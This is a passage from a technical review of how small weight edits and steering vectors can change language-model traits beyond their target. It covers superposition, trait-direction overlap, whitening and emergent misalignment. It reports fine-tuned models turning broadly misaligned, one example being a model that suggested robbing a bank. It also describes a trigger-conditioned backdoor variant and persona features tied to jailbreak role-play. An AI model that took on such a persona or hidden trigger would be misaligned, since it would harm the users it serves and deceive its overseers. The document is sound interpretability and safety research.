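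### How much a fixed vector can change

Choosing between two options is a simple behavior, but fixed vectors can also change long chains of reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four models and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which they added to the residual stream at the end of that layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this comes to 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or less than 0.002% as many numbers as the model has weights. They compared the vectors with rank-4 adapters and with full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy (%) on MATH, a set of competition problems, after training on other problems from the same collection:

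| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | Rank-4 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors produced most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every model, and a larger gain in one. After training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they also brought Llama 3.1 8B to 22.8% on a different problem set, MATH, compared with 16.9% for full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues conclude that training amplified skills the models already had. They assume for this argument that a vector can only strengthen existing features.

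Part of the gain probably comes from learning the answer format. The scoring counted only answers in a required box, which an untrained model may leave out even when it solves the problem. In *Not How Many, But Which*, a study of which adapter weights to train, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) measured untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B at 17.4% on MATH, not 1.5%. The gains for the two models that started near 30% are safer evidence. Sinii and colleagues also used dozens of vectors at once and measured only mathematics.

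A single write is enough in some cases. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model manipulates the user into saying a secret word. They then asked the models about themselves, for example "Do you write secure or insecure code?", and counted the answers that fitted the training. They compared a rank-one adapter on one MLP matrix with rank-32 adapters on every layer (their appendix gives the rank as 64). They also replaced the rank-one adapter with a single vector that they trained directly:

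| Share of answers that fit the training | Rank one, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | Single trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial risk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The rank-one adapter matched the much larger ones on the first two tasks and did somewhat worse in the word game. For each task, Bozoukov and colleagues placed it at the best of the layers they tried, and that layer differed between tasks.

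A direction can evidently have strong effects within one domain without affecting another much. Bozoukov and colleagues used one Qwen model for both risk and code, and tested the vectors from each task on the other task's questions. The vectors that changed how the model described its attitude to risk gave a score of at most 0.22 on the questions about its code, and the code vectors gave at most 0.11 on the questions about risk. The cosines between the two tasks' directions were also low, between −0.27 and 0.19, but this is weak evidence on its own because Wang and colleagues got low cosines between vectors trained for the same task.

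### Where an update writes matters more than its size

Most small updates change a model very little, even though a single vector can change it a lot. Sehanobish and Lovering show this with low-rank adapters. In each adapter BA, they fixed A at random values, started B at zero and trained only a small number of B's entries. They chose these entries either at random or by the highest gradient scores on a few dozen examples. One score was higher for entries whose gradients agreed in sign across examples, and the other was higher for entries with large gradients of either sign.

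Under reinforcement learning, the choice of entries made a large difference in some models. With 10,000 trainable entries out of roughly 20 million adapter parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 9.5% to 9.8% on GSM8K with random entries, and to 64.2% or 63.2% with entries chosen by gradient scores. A full adapter reached 62.8%. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B went from 53.6% to 55.2% with random entries and to about 75% with selected ones. Random entries did better in some models that already had instruction training. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, they raised MATH accuracy from 43.6% to 50.2%, nearly as much as selected entries did.

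The size of the update does not explain the difference. On 100 MATH problems, Sehanobish and Lovering compared each trained Qwen model's 25 most likely tokens with the original model's. Random and selected updates had similar effective norms, but the selected ones changed the predictions substantially while the random ones left them almost unchanged. For a given norm, selected updates also changed the predictions more than full adapters did.

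Between 70% and 98% of the selected entries were in the first five layers, but the predictions changed most in the late layers. We would expect this if later layers read an early write and build on it. Later layers can also undo a write. Sehanobish and Lovering cite earlier work in which later computation often corrected rank-one edits to early layers, and suggest that training instead produces changes that build up through the layers.

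A defender of small edits could take comfort in the random updates, since a typical small change seems to be harmless. But these random updates also failed at their intended task. And when Sehanobish and Lovering used supervised fine-tuning instead, random entries worked nearly as well as selected ones. On seven tests of language understanding and reasoning, 50,000 random entries took the average score of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 53.0% to 61.6%, compared with about 62% for selected entries and 62.4% for a full adapter. (In the other four models, even the full adapter gained less than two points, so the comparison says little.)

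They trace the difference to the gradients. When this Qwen model was trained with supervised fine-tuning, successive gradients pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.76, so small steps added up even in randomly chosen entries. In reinforcement learning, the average was 0.04, and most of the steps cancelled. Choosing entries at random therefore gives little protection in the kind of training a developer would most likely use to make an assistant more considerate.

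In *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured*, a preprint from September 2026, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues make a similar claim about write directions, but their evidence is weaker. They trained adapters on a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 32.4% to 61.3%. Accuracy was still 53.1% when they kept only the part of the update that wrote along directions found in a warm-up stage of training, but 31.3% when they kept only the part along random directions. However, the random directions contained 0.6% of the update's squared norm, compared with 95.9% for the warm-up directions, so this test mostly compares a large update with a tiny one.

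In a better test, Sato and colleagues took a partly trained adapter, restricted it to either learned or random directions, and continued training. Accuracy reached 57.0% with the learned directions and 32.2% with the random ones. Even here, switching to random directions probably discarded most of what the adapter had learned, so those runs started at a disadvantage. The gap was also much smaller in some cases, such as 69.0% against 66.6% for a Llama model on yes-or-no questions. With two random seeds and at most 256 test questions per task, a gap of that size could be chance. All the adapters were in four fairly late layers, so the finding that the strongest directions were in late layers doesn't conflict with the early placement that Sehanobish and Lovering found.

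The harmlessness of random small updates is therefore weak evidence that small trait edits are harmless. Training favors changes that affect the target behavior, and the developer keeps an edit only if the trait visibly changes. A small edit selected this way very likely writes to directions that later layers are sensitive to. If the circuits behind other traits are also sensitive to those directions, the edit will change those traits too.

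## Superposition and overlap between trait directions

An edit that makes an assistant more agreeable will also affect its honesty if the circuits behind honesty read from a direction that overlaps with the one the edit writes to. Some overlap is unavoidable because language models seem to represent far more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

### More features than dimensions

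Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in toy models, very small networks that have to store more features than they have neurons. They argued that superposition arises when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because features that share space then rarely interfere with each other. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two neurons represent six features. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the six have to overlap. If they were evenly spaced around a circle, each would have a cosine of 0.5 with its neighbors. Features that often occur together end up next to each other, and features that never occur together can point in opposite directions without causing errors.

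In a real model with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with either sign. An edit that adds a vector along the agreeableness direction therefore shifts the activations along a typical unrelated direction by only about 1.6% of that vector's length. However, the squares of these shifts average 1/4,096 of the vector's squared length, so across 100,000 features they add up to about 24 times that squared length. Averaged over all the directions in which an edit could write, this total is the same however the 100,000 feature directions are arranged.

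Later layers may suppress most of this leakage, because many neurons stay close to zero unless their input passes a threshold. Suppose an edit writes a vector of length 10, and a neuron that detects another feature activates only when its input is above 1. A typical random overlap has a cosine of about 0.016, which gives that neuron an input of 0.16. The largest of 100,000 random overlaps would have a cosine of about 0.07, which gives an input of 0.7. A feature with a cosine of 0.4 to the edited trait would give an input of 4, well above the threshold.

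But thresholds don't block every leak. If the developer doubled the write to length 20, the largest accidental leak would reach 1.4 and pass the threshold too. A neuron that is already active also responds to small changes, and an attention head copies values without any threshold.

### Accidental overlap and overlap in meaning

When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, unrelated features overlap slightly by accident. Related features can overlap much more, because they mean similar things or often occur in the same texts. Only overlap due to similar meaning could plausibly produce a coherent change of character.

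Suppose that 50 features make up a dishonest manner, that later layers add up their strengths, and that an edit adds a vector of length 1 to the model's activations. If the vector overlaps with the features by accident, about half the cosines are positive and half negative, so their effects mostly cancel and the sum changes by only about 0.11. If every cosine is 0.3 because the features are related to the edited trait, the sum changes by 15. Accidental overlap would also differ between models, so it can't easily explain why the same side effect appears in several model families.

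Most of the overlaps researchers find between trait directions are far too large to be accidental. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten directions, two for each of the Big Five, the broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. Each direction was the difference between a model's average activations when the prompt encouraged a trait and when it discouraged it. The cosine was 0.75 between calm and dependable, 0.64 between outgoing and careless, and −0.71 between calm and careless, although Feng and colleagues describe the directions as approximately orthogonal. They attribute these overlaps to associations and stereotypes in the training text.

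*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports the same pattern of overlap between trait directions in every model it used for calibration. Honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) had positive cosines with one another on average, and so did sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The average cosine between the two groups was negative. If the overlaps were accidental, their signs would be random rather than consistent across models.

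### A geometric account of emergent misalignment

Minegishi and colleagues use superposition to explain why training on insecure code can lead to emergent misalignment. They treat the activation vector h at one token position as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength fᵢ:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training on insecure code pushes h along the insecure-code direction, so they approximate the change as Δh ≈ α d_insecure, where α is a number that sets its size. The strength of any other feature j is the dot product of its direction with h. It therefore changes by

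Δfⱼ ≈ α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

If α is 10 and a toxic feature has a cosine of 0.2 with the insecure-code direction, the toxic feature rises by 2, even if nothing in the training data is overtly toxic. The derivation assumes that training writes only along the insecure-code direction, and it doesn't show that later layers turn the increase into harmful text.

To test the idea, Minegishi and colleagues trained five open models with LoRA on either secure or insecure code. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as "What is your wish?", and counted the replies that a judge model rated as coherent but misaligned. They found feature directions with sparse autoencoders, similar to the one in Neural FOXP2. For each kind of text (secure code, insecure code and toxic language), they selected the 100 features whose activity correlated best with it. They measured the overlap between two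 groups by averaging the highest cosines between their features:

| Model | Overlap of secure code with toxic | Overlap of insecure code with toxic | Misaligned replies after secure code | Misaligned replies after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
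| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

Insecure-code features were closer to toxic-language features than secure-code features were in every model. In Gemma 2 2B, features for incorrect health, career and legal advice were also closer (cosines of 0.25 to 0.28) than those for correct advice (about 0.05). The highest of 100 random cosines in that model's 2,304 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the secure-code features were about as close to the toxic ones as random directions would be, while the insecure-code features were much closer. If this geometry does explain emergent misalignment, the cause is overlap in meaning. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from discussions of insecure code that also contain hostile language, though they offer this only as an intuition.

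The size of the overlap poorly predicts how misaligned a model becomes. Llama had the largest overlap but fewer misaligned replies than three of the other models, and gpt-oss had many misaligned replies despite a small overlap. Minegishi and colleagues point to the Gemma models, where the overlap and the number of misaligned replies fall together. But secure code also produced misaligned replies. If we subtract those, insecure code added 41 in the 2B model and 47 in the 9B model, which reverses the order of these two models. Something other than overlap must also explain the 56 misaligned replies after secure code, since the overlap there was no greater than chance.

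Minegishi and colleagues also used the geometry to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the samples whose features were closest to toxic ones, and trained Gemma 2 2B on the rest. The model gave 57 misaligned replies, compared with 87 without filtering. It gave 84 when they removed half the samples at random, and 59 when a language model chose which samples to remove. Training on secure code alone produced 56, so the filter eliminated almost all the misalignment that the insecure code added.

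The filter could have reduced misalignment just by removing the insecure samples, in which case the result would be weak evidence about geometry. However, the model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half, with a perplexity of 1.760 compared with 1.766. The filter therefore probably kept a fair amount of insecure code and removed the more harmful part of it. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, because they did not move features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment changed.

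Training on different harmful datasets may also move a model toward more than one region of activation space. Earlier work extracted "misalignment directions" from models trained on different datasets and found that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that those datasets were already similar and that insecure code lies further away. In one experiment, Olmo 3.1 32B had become misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction from its activations reduced the misalignment, but removing the direction extracted from a version trained on insecure code increased it. A developer who relied on a single "toxic" direction as a warning sign could therefore miss some side effects or make them worse.

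### Correcting for overlap between listed values

If a developer knows the directions of several traits, they can remove the overlap between them with simple algebra. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) does this for four values that can shape an answer about climate change: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and the ethics of future generations. The method adds steering vectors to the activations without changing the weights, but the same algebra applies to the vector that a rank-one weight edit adds to the activations.

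The Gram matrix G contains the dot product of every pair of directions. If each direction has length 1, the diagonal entries are 1 and the rest are cosines. Pan and colleagues obtained directions for values in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing activations under prompts that did and didn't stress a value. The cosines between these directions were between 0.70 and 0.85. For directions from classifiers trained to detect the same values, they were below 0.20, so part of the overlap may come from how researchers extract the directions. About 71% of the variance in one set of prompt-based directions lay along a single shared direction, which may reflect a general increase in how opinionated the replies are.

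Adding one unit of direction 1 also moves the activations along direction 2 by the corresponding entry of G, so if the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the activations move 0.8 units along direction 2. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues multiply the list of requested changes, w, by the inverse of G and add each direction in the resulting amount. Suppose agreeableness and deference have a cosine of 0.8, and a developer wants one more unit of agreeableness with no change in deference. The correction adds 2.78 units of the agreeableness direction and subtracts 2.22 units of the deference direction. The activations then move 2.78 − 0.8 × 2.22 = 1 unit along agreeableness and 0.8 × 2.78 − 2.22 = 0 units along deference.

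The guarantee covers only the directions in the list, because the inverse of G contains no information about any others. Suppose a third trait, optimism, has a cosine of 0.5 with agreeableness and 0 with deference. Without the correction, one unit of agreeableness moves the activations by 0.5 along optimism. With the correction, it moves them by 2.78 × 0.5 = 1.39. The correction removes the side effect on deference but nearly triples the one on optimism, because it has to add much more of the agreeableness direction to produce the same change in agreeableness.

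Pan and colleagues suggest adding any value worth protecting to the list, but a developer can add one, such as optimism, only after thinking of it. For example, Feng and colleagues found that steering a Qwen model to be more inventive raised its rate of unsafe replies to harmful prompts from 25.3% to 29.8%. A list of only personality traits would not have included the safety of replies.

Pan and colleagues measured the results in Llama 3.2 3B by asking a judge model which of two replies, one steered and one not, placed more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered reply won on the target value, and spillover is how often it won on the other three. In both cases, 50% means no change. The net steering effect is the difference between them. The table compares directions averaged over many prompt pairs with directions from a principal component analysis of similar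 pairs:

| Directions | Corrected | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Averaged | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
| Principal component | No | 53.3% | 49.6% | 3.7% |
| Principal component | Yes | 57.5% | 49.5% | 7.8% |

Most of the rise from 5.9% to 14.0% came from lower spillover, which was already close to 50% before the correction. Spillover fell to 42.9%, meaning that the steered replies emphasized the other values less than the unsteered replies did. This helps if the goal is to make one value stand out, but an edit with trait locality would leave the others unchanged. The principal-component directions are better evidence for the correction, since the target effect rose by about four points while spillover stayed near 50%. However, an average near 50% could still result from a rise in one value and a fall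 in another.

The correction also improved the net effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 1.0% to 3.4% for the averaged directions, with 100 test questions. In the smaller model, a plain instruction to emphasize the target value did about as well as the corrected vectors (16.9% compared with 14.0%, not a statistically significant difference).

### How well cosines predict side effects

The uncorrected results also give a reason not to read too much into cosines. The averaged directions overlapped so heavily that, based on the geometry, the other three values should have risen almost as much as the target. In the judge's comparisons, they hardly changed on average.

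Feng and colleagues also found that traits overlapped less in behavior than in direction. The nervous and careless directions had a cosine of 0.60. When they added two units of the nervous direction, the nervousness score rose by 83.8 points on a 100-point scale and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18% as much. With one unit, the increases were 32.6 and 7.7 points, a ratio of 24%. Hunter and colleagues found a similar median ratio of 27% across 24 traits.

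These ratios compare different scales, so it helps to compare the two directions' effects on carelessness alone. One unit of the careless direction raised carelessness by 81 points, while one unit of the nervous direction raised it by only 7.7. If the two directions were about equally long and their whole overlap affected carelessness, one unit of the nervous direction would act like 0.6 units of the careless one and would probably have raised carelessness by much more. Most of what the two directions share evidently doesn't make replies careless.

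A developer might try to avoid side effects by making the trait directions perpendicular, but this could weaken the edit if the traits overlap in meaning. If the calm and dependable directions have a cosine of 0.75, removing the dependable component from the calm direction leaves a vector 66% as long, and some of what was removed may belong to calmness. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* that the Big Five traits occupy a shared low-rank subspace. If that subspace has fewer than five dimensions, five directions inside it can't all be perpendicular to one another.

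But trait directions can sometimes be separated without losing control over the traits. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) trains the vectors one after another, adjusting each for how the previous ones have shifted the activations. The resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular and still gave independent control over several traits. Training can apparently find usable directions that projecting the vectors afterward would miss, though this method has not yet been shown to work on models with 70 billion weights or more.

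Two edits can have low cosine similarity in activation space and still have similar effects, including side effects. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, trained steering vectors for the same behaviors with seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behavior pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Wang and colleagues found the same when they retrained a vector with different random seeds.

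### Whitening

Cosines mislead partly because a model's activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Two trait directions can have a high cosine simply because both lie partly along these high-variance directions. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in channel 1 and 1 in channel 2, and the channels are uncorrelated. The directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98. If each channel is instead measured in units of its standard deviation, the directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

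When channels are correlated, the calculation uses C, the covariance matrix of the activations. The whitened cosine of directions u and v is

uᵀC⁻¹v / √((uᵀC⁻¹u)(vᵀC⁻¹v))

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, applied whitening to misalignment directions in Qwen2.5 models. They compared the direction in a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the direction in the version trained as an assistant. The cosine was about 0.80 before whitening and 0.31 after it. Random directions in Qwen2.5-32B's 5,120 dimensions would typically have a cosine of 0.014, so the two models' directions still overlap, but much less than they appeared to before whitening.

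Even a partly shared direction can affect behavior. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model then gave misaligned replies 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same size. The random directions had little effect, which fits the argument that accidental overlap produces noise rather than a coherent character.

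Whitened cosines also have problems. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates C from 600 activation vectors per layer. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 600 vectors leave most directions with no measured variation. The method therefore adds a small constant, 0.001, to every variance, and the result can depend on that constant. The whitened cosine between the safety direction and the direction it was compared with also varied by layer, from +0.47 in the first layer to −0.23 in layer 30.

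Whether the raw or the whitened cosine better predicts a side effect depends on how later layers read the residual stream. If a circuit detects trait v by reading along v, adding u to the stream changes the circuit's input by v·u, so the raw overlap matters. But a good linear classifier gives less weight to directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons, and reads roughly along C⁻¹v. A circuit that works the same way would respond to vᵀC⁻¹u, the numerator of the whitened cosine. Developers rarely know which kind of circuit is closer to what the model uses, so they should compute both cosines and also test the behavior directly.

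For one kind of weight edit, the whitened overlap does give the side effect exactly, at least in the output of the edited matrix. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, studied methods that update facts with rank-one changes to an MLP matrix. These methods treat the matrix as a store in which one activation vector, the key, retrieves another, the value. To give key kₑ a new value, the update reads along C⁻¹kₑ, where C now describes the keys. The output for another key kⱼ then changes by a fraction p of the intended change:

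p = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

This fraction is zero only if the two keys are perpendicular after whitening. After many edits, the interference with an old fact is the sum of these terms, one for each edit. Hu, Cao and colleagues say this sum causes models to break down after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. They found nonzero overlap in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most values of p were close to zero, but a few were large, and facts overlapped less in larger models.

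How fast the interference grows depends on whether the edits' contributions add up or cancel out. If 100 edits of equal size each have a p of 0.02 with random signs, the total interference is about 0.2 times the size of a single edit. If all the signs agree and all the changes point the same way, it is 2 times. The result applies only partly to trait edits, because p describes which inputs an edit affects. An update to one fact should leave every other key unchanged, whereas a developer wants an agreeableness edit to affect almost every prompt. Even if p were zero for every unrelated fact, that edit could still change honesty in the conversations it affects.

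## Traits that change together as parts of a persona

An edit to agreeableness could change honesty even if the two trait directions did not overlap. Language models learn from text by and about people, and some traits tend to occur together in people. Someone who flatters the boss, for example, is more likely to hide bad news. If a model represents such combinations as characters, or personas, training that strengthens one trait of a character may strengthen the others too. That would undermine the third assumption behind premise 2, that models learn traits separately.

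### Training examples as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim that it is original. The persona selection model is a theory about AI assistants, not a neural network. According to the theory, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly interact with.

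To predict side effects under this theory, a developer should ask what sort of character would give the reply in each training example, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. A person who used those names probably lived in the 19th century, when the country had 38 states.

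The strictest version of the theory treats training as Bayesian updating. If the Assistant is character k with probability pₖ before training, then after one example

new pₖ ∝ pₖ × P(reply | message, character k)

Suppose the Assistant is a careful programmer with probability 97%, a careless one with probability 2% and a malicious one with probability 1%. The careful programmer would leave a security hole in a piece of code 1% of the time, the careless one 30% of the time and the malicious one 90% of the time. After two examples of code with security holes, the probabilities of the three characters become about 1%, 18% and 81%. If only the malicious character gives harmful answers to unrelated questions, and does so half the time, the share of harmful answers rises from 0.5% to about 40%, although the training data contained no such answers.

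The calculation depends on which characters fit the examples, not on the number of weights that change or the rank of the update. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three programmers might have written it, and the probabilities would barely have moved. This fits a result that Marks and colleagues cite, in which models trained on insecure code that users had explicitly requested did not become broadly misaligned.

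The same reasoning applies to the agreeable assistant. Either a tactful, honest person or a flatterer could have written any one of the considerate training replies. But if none of a thousand replies corrects a user, the author is more likely to be a flatterer.

After thousands of examples of insecure code, a literal Bayesian update would leave almost no probability on the careful programmer, yet models trained on them still answer most questions harmlessly. This doesn't refute the strict version, since a malicious character might hide its intentions, but Marks and colleagues consider that version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

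### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained security holes. As Drake and Eberstadt describe the data, the holes included openings for database attacks and overly permissive file settings, and were not mentioned in the replies. The fine-tuned model then answered free-form questions unrelated to code. A judge model scored each answer for alignment and coherence, and coherent answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned.

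GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so about 50% of the time. The rate was only 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model that Betley and colleagues trained with rank-32 adapters. Drake and Eberstadt repeated the Qwen experiment and found a rate of 6.6% (95% confidence interval 4.3% to 10.1%).

The main control pairs the same kind of coding requests with secure replies. When Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-32 adapters on a general-purpose Qwen model, 3.41% of all its answers were misaligned after insecure code, compared with about 0.1% after secure code. The insecure replies, rather than training on code in general, must therefore have caused most of the effect in this model. In a small Gemma model, however, Minegishi and colleagues found many misaligned replies after secure code.

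Hunter and colleagues describe another variant, in which the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It then gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present. That edit had input locality without trait locality, because it affected only prompts with the trigger but changed much of the model's character on them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that training on bad advice, like training on insecure code, can make a model broadly misaligned. (A different Wang and colleagues trained the steering vectors on Gemma.) They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Bad advice had this effect in every field, while good advice did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered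 a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues obtained similar results when they used reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, o3-mini, with only a score for how inaccurate each reply was. A score carries much less information than a written reply, so it could hardly have taught the model a new character in detail. They suggest that training instead drew on a representation the model already had. The reasoning of some of these models also mentioned alternative characters, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

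### Persona features in GPT-4o

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the model's middle layer while it processed ordinary text. This gave them 2.1 million features. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning in three steps:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
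2. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o and measured how misaligned its answers became.
3. They kept the ten features with the strongest effects, after adjusting the strength of each so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

All ten features could make the original model misaligned, and subtracting them from misaligned models reduced the misalignment. The strongest one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Several others were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

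"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that the model learned various characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning that rewards bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives bad advice, because this makes the training replies more likely, and the character's other traits would grow stronger too. Steering experiments show that persona features can cause misalignment, but they don't show that each feature is one complete character. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors.

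The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the comparison. When only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code or bad health advice, the feature was already noticeably more active, although none of the model's answers counted as misaligned. In the mixtures tested, answers became misaligned once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A developer who tested only behavior could miss a change in the model that would affect its answers after more training.

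Further training on good examples quickly reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Afterwards, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of training on good health advice left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The broad change of character and the narrow coding habit are therefore at least partly separate, which is hard to explain if the habit itself caused the misaligned answers.

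Emergent misalignment may involve losing a good character as well as gaining a bad one. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports a second group of features, several related to answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening these features made misaligned models behave better, but most had little ability to make a model misaligned.

### Transplanting and removing a misalignment direction

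Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a misalignment direction from a Qwen2.5 model that had harmful training into one that did not, to test whether it has the same effect there. They computed the direction by averaging the first model's activations over misaligned replies and subtracting the average over aligned ones.

Transplanted directions produced misaligned replies at an average rate of 2.83% over three training runs, against about 1.1% for random directions. The average excludes a fourth run, which produced too few misaligned replies to compute a direction. In a larger test with 2,000 replies per condition, one transplanted direction gave a rate of 3.55%, compared with 0.90% for random directions and 0.55% for the unmodified model. A direction for sentiment gave 0.38% in a smaller sample. The misaligned replies came from all eight test questions.

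These rates are low, but 3.55% is about the rate the insecure-code adapter produced. One added vector can apparently reproduce most of the training's broad effect, though Drake and Eberstadt chose its strength from the range where it worked best. At higher strengths, the model stopped writing coherently.

They also tested whether a model's misalignment depends on its direction. They used a model they had trained on bad medical advice, because 21.4% of its replies were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction from the activations in one group of layers reduced this to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it at about 22%. Removing the model's own direction in every layer reduced the rate to 3.1% but made the replies less coherent. The removal in one group of layers is the cleaner test, and it left nearly half of the misaligned replies, so the direction explains only part of the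 behavior.

This removal experiment and the work on GPT-4o both used full fine-tuning, so neither involved a small update. The experiments are evidence that models have personas and that training can strengthen them. A low-rank update could also strengthen them.

The bad character also varies with the training data. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions produced by training on insecure code and on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. After whitening, the cosines between them ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between directions from repeated runs on insecure code. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehavior, and that no single feature reproduced any of the mixtures.

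### Spillover across 24 traits

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case, since few developers would train an assistant on deliberately harmful replies. Hunter and colleagues studied a more ordinary range of traits, from agreeableness and care for animals to narcissism and power-seeking. They used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They raised each trait in up to four ways:

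- a system prompt that asked for the trait
- eight example replies in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning on 50 example replies
- reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that here rewarded replies for scoring high on the trait

Both kinds of training used rank-32 adapters, but they still changed traits other than the target. These off-target traits changed more when the target changed more. The median ratio of off-target to target change was 0.27, and it stayed between 0.20 and 0.31 when Hunter and colleagues looked separately at each method, type of model and direction of change. They did not try full fine-tuning or other ranks, so they could not tell whether the low rank reduced the off-target changes at all.

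The off-target changes followed a pattern. Hunter and colleagues took 19 of the traits and used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying quantities that would explain why many scores rise and fall together. Three clusters accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and care for the user, which moved opposite to punitiveness, spitefulness and neuroticism
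- honesty and humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

The same clusters appeared in all three models, with a similarity of at least 0.92, while shuffled data rarely exceeded 0.58. But the analysis pooled prompted and trained models. The supervised fine-tuning runs alone, at most 18 per model, supported only one or two clusters.

Sycophancy fell in a different cluster from agreeableness, which is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants a more agreeable assistant. However, Hunter and colleagues excluded the most relevant runs, in which supervised fine-tuning failed to raise agreeableness in either of the two chat models, perhaps because both were already very agreeable.

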